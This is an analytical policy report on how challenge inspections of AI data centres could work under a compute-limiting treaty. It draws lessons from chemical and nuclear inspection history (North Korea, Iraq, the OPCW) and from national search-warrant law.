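|---|---|---|
| A "concern" about possible non-compliance | Chemical convention | A challenge inspection |
| Data from monitoring stations or a state's own technical means | Test ban treaty (not in force) | An on-site inspection |
| "Credible information" | AI draft, November 2025 | A challenge inspection |
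| "Credible evidence" | AI draft, November 2025 | "Protective actions", up to military strikes |
| "Reasonable grounds" to believe | OPCW team that identifies users of chemical weapons | A published finding of responsibility |
| "Fully conclusive" evidence | International Court of Justice, for the gravest charges | A judgment against a state |

The chemical convention has the lowest threshold. An inspection request must include the information behind the concern, and states must not make unfounded requests, but Tucker notes that the treaty sets no standard of evidence and doesn't require the accuser to reveal its sources. The test ban treaty restricts the type of evidence instead of its strength. That makes sense for explosions, which shake the ground, but if an AI treaty had the same rule, a whistleblower's report alone couldn't justify an inspection.

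Governments also talk about "compelling evidence", a phrase with no fixed legal meaning. If it means evidence that leaves little room for an innocent explanation, it is a reasonable standard for penalties but too strict for inspections, because a state that already had such evidence would hardly need to inspect. Even when imposing penalties, governments can't wait for certainty. The IAEA has long argued that absolute proof of compliance or violation is impossible and that it has to draw "reasonable" inferences from all the information it has.

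The AI draft's standards for an inspection and a military strike differ by one word, with "information" required for an inspection and "evidence" for a strike. The draft also requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, but the member planning the strike would judge its own evidence beforehand. A treaty should define the difference between the two standards. For an inspection, "credible information" could mean information that comes from an instrument or a person with direct knowledge, identifies a place and an activity, and includes something inspectors can check. The power reading alone would probably not meet this standard, because it doesn't identify the activity. State A would meet it with the employee's report.

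### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It took more than six years, so the agency was already suspicious when the agreement took effect in April 1992 (Findlay 2015, *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*).

North Korea declared its nuclear material that May, and the first inspectors arrived three weeks later. Laboratory analysis of its plutonium contradicted the declaration, showing that North Korea had reprocessed spent fuel to separate out the plutonium at least once before the date it had declared. Purified plutonium gradually produces another element, americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was purified.

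The agency held several rounds of talks with North Korea before accusing it of anything, since a country new to inspections might have made an honest mistake. In September North Korea kept some inspectors out of facilities at its Yongbyon nuclear complex and cut their direct contact with headquarters. The agency also had evidence of two undeclared waste sites there, where samples might show how much plutonium the country had really made. In December Hans Blix, the agency's director-general, asked for "visits" to the sites, avoiding the more provocative term "special inspection". He later formally requested a special inspection, and North Korea refused.

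Blix took the case to a closed meeting of the agency's board on 22 February 1993. The board saw American satellite images, the first time in the agency's history that US intelligence had been shared with it. They showed a trench running from the reprocessing laboratory to an underground waste tank. North Korea's ambassador called the images fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed forcing the issue, but three days later the board unanimously demanded access.

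North Korea still refused, and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found it in non-compliance on 1 April by 28 votes to two, with four abstentions. The Security Council took until 11 May to pass a resolution, and because of Chinese opposition the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the main plants at Yongbyon, but the agency never got answers to its original questions.

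The evidence was strong because the samples and the images were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. A laboratory error could have given the wrong age for the plutonium, and the photograph of the trench could have been forged, but neither fault would have caused the other. The declaration also mattered because it provided a record to check the samples against. A chip register could serve the same purpose in an AI treaty.

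Nine months passed between the first inspection and the board's demand for access. That delay was tolerable for buried nuclear waste, but the warehouse could do about 190 times the banned amount of training in that time.

### Iraq, 2002–03

Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, and UN and IAEA inspectors spent most of the 1990s finding and dismantling them. By 1997 the IAEA saw no significant discrepancy between what it knew of Iraq's nuclear programme and what Iraq had declared. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq didn't let them back for almost four years. During that time, foreign governments relied on satellites, intercepts and defectors.

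In 2002 the American and British governments stated with great confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to rebuild its nuclear programme. On 8 November the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to make a full declaration and cooperate immediately with inspectors. Inspectors returned that month, with Blix now in charge of the chemical, biological and missile teams. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the American case to the Council.

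Most of the main allegations were false. The aluminium tubes, which the US government believed were for enriching uranium, fitted Iraq's artillery rockets, as the IAEA had concluded before the war. The agency also found that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. Blix later said that his inspectors had found something at only three of the sites that intelligence services suggested, and none of it was a weapon of mass destruction.

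The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. American intelligence circulated nearly a hundred reports based on his account, which he admitted in 2011 he had made up. Those reports should have counted as one source, but their number made the claim look well supported.

A US-led coalition invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, although neither inspectorate had reported a "material breach", the resolution's term for a serious violation. Findlay writes that the coalition's own search for banned weapons was fruitless.

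Given Iraq's record, the allegations justified inspections, but it was a mistake to treat them as grounds for war while inspectors were finding that several of them were wrong. Inspections still couldn't have settled everything. Iraq readmitted the inspectors only under threat of invasion, and the inspectors couldn't prove that it had destroyed every old shell and chemical stock.

It was also hard to say how much obstruction should count as a violation. A television interviewer asked Blix where he would draw the line if cars escorting his inspectors kept getting flat tyres. He answered, "Somewhere between one and two," and later admitted that the question had no good short answer.

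### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection on the basis of a concern alone. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had done so between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and July 2025. There was still no sign of a first request in early December 2026. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations, and Cuba had accused the United States, but neither accuser asked for an inspection.

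One explanation is that governments want to protect their sources. Inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, and anything governments tell the 41-member council is likely to leak. But an accuser can build its public case on press reports and pass sensitive details to the inspectors privately. Secrecy also can't explain every case. In 2018 the United States, Britain and France were confident enough about a Syrian research centre to fire 76 missiles at it. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead.

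Governments may also fear a retaliatory inspection of their own sites. Greengarden thinks the council would block one as frivolous. That seems too optimistic, because blocking it would take 31 votes, as many as blocking a serious request. He also suggests that several states make the request together, which would at least spread the risk of retaliation.

An inspection that finds nothing could embarrass the accuser and help the accused, but it shouldn't count as proof of innocence. Suppose State A is 84 per cent sure about the warehouse, and inspectors would find proof at 60 per cent of guilty sites. If they find nothing, the probability of guilt falls only to about 68 per cent. The accused government would still announce that it had been cleared, and many people would believe it.

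Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This patron can punish the accuser and veto sanctions afterwards, which makes an inspection seem less worthwhile. But the patron would struggle to block an inspection in the council, and no one has requested a challenge inspection of a state without a patron either.

The best-supported explanation is that members have found less confrontational options. The OPCW has sent special missions to several countries, including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Its teams visited Ukraine three times at the government's request and confirmed the presence on the battlefield of CS, a riot control agent that the convention bans as a method of warfare. Such visits need no vote and don't require the accused state to give inspectors access to anything.

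Governments were still taking this approach in 2026. In March, Britain backed OPCW technical help for Ukraine's own investigations and urged Sudan to publish the findings of its inquiry into alleged chemical attacks, in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Fenin (2026) reported in *Следствие везли*, an article in the Russian daily Izvestia, that Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expected OPCW experts to visit in 2027.

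The longer states avoid challenge inspections, the harder it becomes to request one. Bertha expects the first challenge inspection to attract enormous political and media attention, along with unrealistic hopes of a clear answer (*The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2021). Participants in Tucker's workshop thought that one or two a year would be healthy, because each would then matter less.

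The gentler options would be much less useful for AI than for chemical weapons, which leave victims and residue, often in a country that is glad to invite investigators. The evidence of a secret training run is inside the suspect site. If governments were as reluctant to request AI inspections as they have been to request chemical ones, most suspicions would probably never be checked.

### Inspections that need no accuser

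Only member states can start an investigation under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the director-general reminded them in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that no state would have to request an inspection. A monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and customers' use of cloud AI services, along with companies' voluntary reports about their own machines. An anomaly in these data would start an inspection, so no state would risk retaliation for making an accusation or have to expose a spy to support one.

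They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, and the proposal depends on this. In a country with 1,000 large computing sites, 20 of them violators, checking every site once with the indicator from the warehouse example would flag 16 violators and 49 innocent sites. That would mean 65 inspections, but the AI drafts allow only 20 a year. Requiring two independent checks to flag a site would cut the number to about 15, of which about 13 would be justified, but the other seven violators would escape.

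Repeated checks make the problem worse. If the network checked every month and each month's errors were independent, it would flag about 46 per cent of innocent sites at least once over a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging the same unusual sites, so the share would be lower, but the owners of those sites would soon lose patience.

The inspectorate could measure how often the trigger raises false alarms at declared sites, where it knows what the chips are doing. Measuring how many violators the trigger catches would be harder because few known violators would be available to test it on, though staged training runs could help. The trigger's exact settings should stay secret, since a company that knew them could keep just below the limit.

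Dropping the requirement for an accuser may not be enough to get inspectors in. The IAEA can demand a special inspection without one, yet it appears to have done so against a country's will only once, in North Korea. An automatic trigger would take the decision away from cautious officials, but the suspect state could still refuse to let inspectors in.

An easier first step would be to request an explanation after each alarm. The November 2025 AI draft gives an accused state five days to answer, and in that time the warehouse could do about three and a half times the banned amount of training. A deadline of a few hours would be safer, and the operator of an innocent site should be able to meet it.

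Triggers would probably work best at finding undeclared sites. Grid data and chip exports would flag a lawful data centre as readily as an unlawful one. But if the treaty required owners to declare every large cluster, very few innocent ones would be missing from the register. An undeclared building with 20,000 AI chips would then justify an inspection, whatever the chips were used for.

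## Getting through the gate while secrets stay protected

Suppose the council has let State A's request go ahead. State B must admit inspectors to the warehouse, but it can still argue about when they enter, which rooms they see and what they may look at. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* has the fullest rules for settling such arguments. The rules are meant to let inspectors enter a chemical plant or an army base without learning secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

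### From notice to entry

The accusing state can hold back the exact location when it files its request. It must supply the location in time for the OPCW's director-general to tell the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It also draws a boundary, called the perimeter, around the area it wants the team to search. For a site that the host has never declared, the latest permitted times are:

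| Hours after notice | Hours after landing | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –12 | The host learns which site the inspectors want |
| 12 | 0 | The inspectors land |
| 24 | 12 | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | 24 | The host accepts the perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | 36 | The inspectors reach the site and take over the watch on its exits |
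| 120 | 108 | Any argument over the perimeter ends and the inspectors go in |
| 204 | 192 | The inspection ends, 84 hours after entry |

A host that used all the time allowed could keep inspectors outside for five days after learning which site they wanted. Much of that time goes to settling the perimeter. The host can propose a different line, as long as it encloses the whole requested area. The experts at Tucker's workshop pointed out that a larger area keeps waiting inspectors farther from sensitive buildings and gives the host more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's line becomes final.

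While they wait to enter, inspectors can film the exits, log the traffic and take air and soil samples from a 50-metre band around the perimeter. They can search departing lorries, within limits they negotiate with the host, but not people or their private cars. Until the inspectors arrive, the host keeps the exit records itself, a procedure the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker.

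Most declared plants have a much shorter timetable. Inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before they enter can last at most three hours. The longest wait after landing is therefore 27 hours instead of 108.

Once inside, the team has 84 consecutive hours unless the host agrees to an extension. Laboratory work takes up much of that time, so Tucker's experts advised collecting samples at least 48 hours before the end. That leaves the team about a day and a half to decide where to sample.

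### What the host may hide

The convention's system of managed access, or negotiated entry, lets a site hide unrelated secrets while answering the inspectors' question. The host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking whether a banned chemical is present. It can ask inspectors to pick a set number of rooms at random. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

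If the host hides an item, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the item is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a shroud, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It must also allow as much access as its constitution permits, a limit that matters most when a company owns the site. It can't use any of these rights to conceal a violation.

British officials tested this approach in trial inspections at government sites. They concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access if staff had prepared carefully. They also found that inspectors grew suspicious when a host seemed too helpful.

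Selecting rooms at random works well only when a violation would take up a lot of space. If inspectors can enter five of a building's 15 rooms and one contains evidence, they have a one-in-three chance of finding it. If three rooms contain evidence, the chance rises to 74 per cent. Some of Tucker's experts wanted inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing their five rooms.

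The 20,000 chips in the warehouse would fill about 625 server racks. If a banned run used half of the chips, and inspectors could recognise it in any rack they opened, they could open ten racks at random and miss it only about once in a thousand times. But a run on 320 chips would fill only ten racks, and inspectors who opened ten at random would find it only about 15 per cent of the time.

Other parts of managed access would transfer badly to AI. Logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects business records while leaving the chemicals available to inspect, but at a data centre the evidence is on the computers. A treaty that copied the chemical list word for word would let State B switch off or cover the machines that inspectors had come to examine. State B would still have a duty to answer by other means, but the treaty would have to define what counts as an answer, such as usage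 records that inspectors can check against the site's power consumption.

An AI inspectorate would also need different staff from the OPCW, which in 2002 didn't recruit experts in forensic computing. Tucker notes that OPCW inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own knowledge allowed.

### How a determined host can stall

In the fictional case at Tucker's workshop, the host delays the inspectors mostly by following the rules. The 30 inspectors have to take four commercial flights because seats are scarce. Four inspectors land first, but the host won't let them leave the capital until the others have arrived and officials have examined all the equipment. The team reaches the site 33 hours after the first landing. The host then announces that nobody will go inside until hour 108.

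The convention requires access "as soon as possible" and within 108 hours at most, so this last delay is open to challenge. But Tucker reports that the US Department of Defense considered the full 108 hours an absolute right, so a host that wants to use all of it can cite US inspection policy.

When the inspectors finally enter, the host has sent the workers home, supposedly to make things easier, and nobody can find some of the keys. The host lets inspectors see five randomly chosen rooms of a laboratory but refuses to open what looks like a high-security area. It also refuses to let them sample some drums of waste and offers treated waste water instead. After 84 hours the team leaves with unanswered questions, and the host tells the council that the accusation was baseless.

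The inspectors' main remedy is their report, which must describe how much access they had and whether it was enough to do their job. This puts pressure on a host that cares about its reputation. But a host that is hiding a violation may still prefer a report of poor cooperation to proof of the violation, and Tucker's experts expected a violator to make that choice.

### Iraq, 1991–98

The Security Council gave Iraq none of these procedural protections. After the 1991 Gulf War it ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It put the IAEA in charge of nuclear inspections and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. The Council demanded immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access for both bodies.

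In June 1991, Iraq kept inspectors waiting at Fallujah after they asked for entry and demanded that nobody move anything. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, wrote in a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the waiting inspectors saw vehicles inside the site loaded with the objects they had come to examine. According to a UN chronology, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots that month to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium.

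In September inspectors found a large collection of nuclear documents and refused to hand some of them back. Iraq held the inspectors in the car park for four days, until the Council threatened enforcement action. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team out of its agriculture ministry for about three weeks, and evidence later gathered there suggested that somebody had removed material in the meantime. In March 1996 inspectors waited up to 17 hours to enter five sites. In September 1997, outside another site, they filmed Iraqis burning documents and tipping the ash into a river.

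The Foreign Service Journal (2010) argued that such delays carried little risk for Saddam Hussein beyond continued sanctions and limited military strikes. The record mostly supports this. French, British and American air raids in January 1993 made Iraq lift a ban on UNSCOM's flights, but within months Iraq was refusing to let the commission install monitoring cameras.

Even so, the inspections achieved a great deal. UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) lists more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tons of chemical agents that the inspectors found and destroyed. They also forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, though Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons. Iraq admitted doing so only after the former head of its weapons programmes fled to Jordan in August. It then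 also handed over documents that had been hidden on a chicken farm.

The worst dispute was over Saddam's palaces. In autumn 1997 Iraq barred inspectors from three places it called presidential sites, and in November it expelled UNSCOM's American staff. They returned after Russia negotiated a deal, but Iraq then declared eight presidential sites off limits, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

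Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, flew to Baghdad in February 1998 and signed a compromise, printed in full in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Iraq-UN Memorandum of Understanding* (1998). Iraq accepted inspections of the eight sites, and the UN agreed that senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors. The detailed procedures, in Annan's *Letter Dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), let the heads of UNSCOM and the IAEA decide when to enter a site and how much notice to give, while the diplomats only observed and reported.

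*Report of the Special Group established for entries into Iraqi presidential sites* (Dhanapala, 1998) records that inspectors made their first visits between 26 March and 2 April. More than a month had passed since the signing, and the inspectors found that the Iraqis had cleared out most of the buildings. UNSCOM wanted to map the sites and hadn't expected a major discovery. The compromise established that no building was exempt, but Iraq had plenty of time to remove anything it wanted to hide.

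Iraq again stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August, and on 31 October it halted all of UNSCOM's work, including monitoring. In December the inspectors withdrew and the air strikes began.

### Spies on the inspection teams

Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spying for the United States, and some of its allegations turned out to be true. In January 1999 the US government confirmed that it had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. American officials passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* cites press reports that information gathered this way helped the United States choose targets for the December strikes.

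Two months later, *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999) reported a second operation, which UNSCOM's chairmen hadn't known about. The commission had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. From March 1996, a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad, so inspectors no longer had to drive out and collect tapes. Gellman's sources said the technicians who built the relays were American intelligence operatives, who had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up ordinary Iraqi military communications.

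Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The US government would neither confirm nor deny it. Gellman cited government employees and documents, which makes his account fairly strong, but this operation is less certain than the one Washington admitted.

The case matters for AI because several proposals depend on permanent monitoring equipment in data centres. That equipment could hide a transmitter, and if Gellman was right, letting the host examine it isn't enough. A treaty could require the two sides to build each device together from parts chosen at random, and forbid any member from supplying both the equipment and the people who maintain it.

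### Why openness is hard to accept

Iraq's behaviour is a central example in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), which argues that states often refuse unrestricted inspections because the openness that would reveal cheating would also reveal their weaknesses. The paper uses this to explain why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to limit them. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

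By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned programmes, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It kept blocking inspectors, mostly at sites connected with Saddam's safety. The office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In recordings seized after the 2003 invasion, Iraqi officials worry that giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

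Coe and Vaynman express the problem as a bargain between a state that might arm and a state that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for future gains, the first state will comply only if:

chance that cheating comes to light × largest reward for complying ≥ (chance that cheating succeeds × gain from success) – cost of cheating

A secret weapons programme comes to light if it succeeds, because the state then reveals the weapon to gain leverage, or if monitors detect it before then. Monitoring has to be better when a state can get what the treaty bans more quickly. Suppose a programme has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in a given period, success is worth 100, the attempt costs 2 and the largest possible reward for complying is 40. To deter it, monitors need at least a 31 per cent chance of detecting a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent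 and nothing else changes, they need at least a 57 per cent chance.

That calculation gives the minimum openness needed to deter cheating. There is also a maximum that the inspected state can safely allow, because beyond it the state's rival would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

The theory fits several historical cases. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower access, with a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect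 whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of a permitted one.

These cases show that officials worried about exposure, but they don't prove that this worry alone prevented agreement. Coe and Vaynman say that the 2003 war would have been avoided if inspections hadn't threatened Saddam's security. That is uncertain, because Washington had been trying to remove him for years and might have continued even with proof that he had disarmed. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree.

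### Model weights and training methods

In AI inspections, the conflict between openness and security depends heavily on what inspectors need to find out. Counting the chips in a warehouse would reveal little else, because inspectors could do it with every screen switched off. Finding out what the chips have computed is much riskier for the owner, because the evidence is stored alongside the model weights and the code that trained them.

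Those two secrets could leak in different ways. Nobody can memorise 140 gigabytes of weights, so a ban on connecting outside devices would partly protect the weights. But a training method may be simple enough for an expert to remember after one look at a screen. A rival that obtained the weights could use the model almost at once, whereas a rival that stole missile drawings would still need years of engineering. Inspectors would also see the cooling plant, the power supply and the guards' routine. This would help a saboteur, and the November 2025 AI draft allows sabotage and military strikes as a last resort.

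Other features of AI make inspections easier to accept. Companies own most data centres, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian sites to expose fewer state secrets than inspections of military ones. The treaty could also limit what inspectors need to see by requiring owners to declare every large cluster. At an undeclared site, inspectors would then only have to find the chips and would not need to see any code. Coe and Vaynman note that governments between the wars could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have spared inspectors from having to tell civilian vehicles from military ones but done huge economic harm. A declaration rule would simplify inspections in a similar way with far less harm.

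At a declared site, where the chips are lawful, inspectors must learn something about the computation. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral body that reports only whether a state has complied, but they add that states must trust it to keep their rivals out, which Iraq could not do with UNSCOM. Another approach, modelled on the INF sensor, is to use a device that checks one thing and records nothing else. Whether anyone can build one for AI is a technical problem. False alarms would also give a state less reason to comply, since it might be punished anyway.

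Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as providing for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. An AI treaty might have a similar gap, and a government that wanted to cheat would then move its training run to a base.

### What the clock means for an AI site

At the speed assumed for the warehouse, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the time that a cluster of any size needs is:

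seconds to reach the limit = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10^14)

The table compares clusters of different sizes with the 24 hours in the fictional treaty and the 120 hours that a host can take under the chemical convention:

| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Done in 24 hours | Done in 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 90 days | 1% of the limit | 6% |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3% | 17% |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 69% | 3.5 times the limit |
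| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3.5 times the limit | 17 times |

With 120 hours' warning, any site with more than about 5,800 chips could start and finish a banned run before inspectors entered. With 24 hours' warning it would need about 29,000 chips, and with two hours' warning about 350,000. Chips twice as fast would halve these chip counts.

At a site with 1,000 chips, short notice could interrupt a run. If State A's request came at a random point in the 29-day run, the company would have about a 17 per cent chance of finishing within 120 hours and a 3 per cent chance within 24. But an interruption may only delay the run, because training software regularly saves its progress so that it can recover from a breakdown. For a model with 70 billion weights, the saved files take up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit line could send to another site in 13 minutes.

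Inspectors would be very unlikely to arrive at the warehouse during a 35-hour run. They would usually be investigating a run that had finished weeks or months earlier, so shorter notice would help mainly by leaving less time to destroy evidence. But an operator can delete records in minutes, long before inspectors could arrive.

The duty to preserve evidence should therefore begin when notice is given, before the inspectors arrive. The chemical convention lets the host wait 24 hours after notice before recording anything, and even then the host only has to record vehicles. An AI treaty could require the host government to order the operator, within an hour, to stop deleting records, leave every machine in place and block large transfers of data out of the building. UNSCOM similarly told Iraq to freeze all movement at a site. Iraq ignored such demands at least twice in September 1997, which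 shows that they achieve little when the government itself is cheating.

A standing rule would be safer. Every large site would keep specified records for several years, whether or not anyone had accused it, and regularly give the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of them. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it changes if anyone alters the file, so an operator could not rewrite the records unnoticed. Missing records could then count as a violation without proof of what they had contained. The rule would need an exception for genuine equipment failures, or an innocent company could be penalised for a broken disk. Undeclared sites would file no fingerprints, so inspectors there would depend on the preservation order and on finding the chips.

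Faster entry also gives a site less time to hide its legitimate secrets. Under the chemical convention, part of the 108 hours is meant for this. Declared data centres could agree in advance with the inspectorate which rooms, screens and files to hide, much as some declared chemical sites have agreements that fix what inspectors may see. Inspectors could then enter within hours without learning much more about those secrets than they would after five days.

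The operator of an innocent site would have its own reason to want inspectors in quickly. If a preservation order stopped all work at the warehouse, and its chips normally rented for two dollars an hour each, the operator would lose about $1 million a day. A 24-hour wait would be an expensive nuisance, but a five-day wait would cost almost $5 million before the inspection began.

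## Entering premises that belong to a company

A private landlord owns the warehouse, and a private company runs it. State B's treaty promise binds neither of them, so State B's officials need a power under national law to make the company open the door. Without that power, they have to break either the treaty or their own law.

A state normally can't use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention relaxes this rule slightly. Its inspection rules, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allow for a host state's constitutional limits on searches. A state whose judges refuse a warrant therefore has some legal defence, but it must still try to answer the accusation another way.

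### The United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause. The leading case on how it applies to business inspections is the Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector asked to inspect an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. Bill Barlow, its president, asked to see a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow turned him away.

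The Court sided with Barlow by five votes to three. It held that the amendment protects business premises as well as homes, so an inspector generally needs either consent or a warrant. But to get a warrant, the government only has to show that it chose the business under reasonable general standards, not that it suspects a violation. A judge can issue this "administrative warrant" without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

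Congress built on this distinction in the 1998 law implementing the chemical convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, a site's owner or operator can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". If the inspection is routine, the government then asks for an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly once officials swear to a list of facts, including that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it properly. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law.

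The detailed steps are in BIS's *Part 717*, the regulations of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover undeclared sites as well as declared ones:

1. Once the OPCW has given its 12 hours' notice, the US government notifies the site's owner and operator at whatever time it considers appropriate. If it can't reach them, it can post the notice on the building.
2. The site has four hours to consent.
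3. If the site refuses, BIS helps the Justice Department to seek a criminal warrant. The judge normally hears only the government's side.
4. The inspectors enter with federal escorts, including an FBI agent. Anyone who wilfully obstructs them breaks the law.

The criminal warrant is the weak point because a member of the convention can request a challenge inspection over a "concern", but an American judge needs probable cause to issue a warrant. Courts describe probable cause as a fair probability and refuse to express it as a number. In the warehouse example, the power reading alone gave a 25 per cent chance of a violation, which might not be enough. The employee's report raised the chance to 84 per cent, which would probably be enough, but only if State A let the judge see the report.

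The government that has to persuade the judge is also the one accused of violating the agreement. If it wanted the inspection to fail, it could file a weak application and blame the court. A treaty could discourage this by holding the host country responsible for any failure to provide access, whatever its judges decide.

Congress could perhaps have set a lower standard, since the Supreme Court didn't require evidence of a violation in Barlow's case. But that case involved inspectors who pick businesses by a neutral rule. A challenge inspection singles out one site because someone suspects it, which looks much more like a criminal search.

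### The president's power to refuse

Under the 1998 law, the president can refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States, without a judge's approval, after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The power covers private factories as well as military bases, and applies to both routine and challenge inspections.

The convention contains no such exception. Its allowance for constitutional limits wouldn't justify a refusal, because the president's power to refuse comes from an ordinary statute. Managed access lets a host protect national security by limiting what inspectors see after they arrive, but it doesn't let the host keep them out. A president who blocked a challenge inspection outright would therefore probably put the United States in breach of the convention. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no president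 has had to decide whether to block one.

The same clause in an AI law would do more damage. A president could honestly say that inspecting almost any leading data centre "may" threaten national security, because the model weights inside are valuable to rivals. China would presumably want an equivalent power, and both countries could then block inspections at home even if the treaty didn't allow it.

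Several smaller limits in the American law would also work badly for AI. For example, nobody may send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad, so other members have to trust an analysis done in the accused country. If the rule covered computer records, inspectors would have to examine them inside the United States. That might be sensible for model weights, which nobody wants taken off site, but it would make a finding based on usage logs easier to dispute.

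The law also bars inspectors from research data unless the convention requires access. Research data is often irrelevant to inspecting a chemical plant, but the records of a training run are research data. An AI law that copied this list of exclusions would need an explicit provision opening training records to inspection.

The U.S. Code bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies from accompanying arms-control inspectors, so a company has less reason to fear that a visit will lead to an unrelated fine. This limit seems worth copying, and an AI law could keep out tax and copyright investigators for the same reason.

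### Britain and Australia

Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a government minister, rather than a judge, signs an authorisation that names the inspectors and describes the area they may enter. Police can use reasonable force to help the inspectors, and anyone who obstructs them can be fined. Nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. In practice, British officials expect cooperation. In its guide for industry, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the UK government promises companies an official escort to help protect their confidential information.

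Australia's procedure falls between the British and American ones. Under the Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, as passed, a minister first declares the building a challenge inspection site. An Australian inspector and an OPCW inspector can then enter with the occupier's consent or a magistrate's warrant. The magistrate has to be satisfied only that entry is "reasonably necessary" for the inspection, and needs no evidence of a crime. The inspectors can use necessary and reasonable force. They can question staff and, if they reasonably believe it will cause no damage, operate computers on the site, which an AI inspection would need to do.

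The British procedure is the fastest, but a company that the minister has wrongly targeted can't go to court until its secrets may already have been disclosed. Australia's magistrate provides an outside check with little delay. In both countries the minister "may" authorise an inspection, so a minister could still block one by doing nothing. The American president has an explicit legal basis for refusing.

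### Unannounced inspections in EU competition law

The European Commission has long experience of entering the premises of unwilling companies. EU competition law allows it to search business premises without warning for evidence of cartels and abuses of market power. It did so in two member states in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission carries out unannounced inspections in chocolate confectionery sector* (2026).

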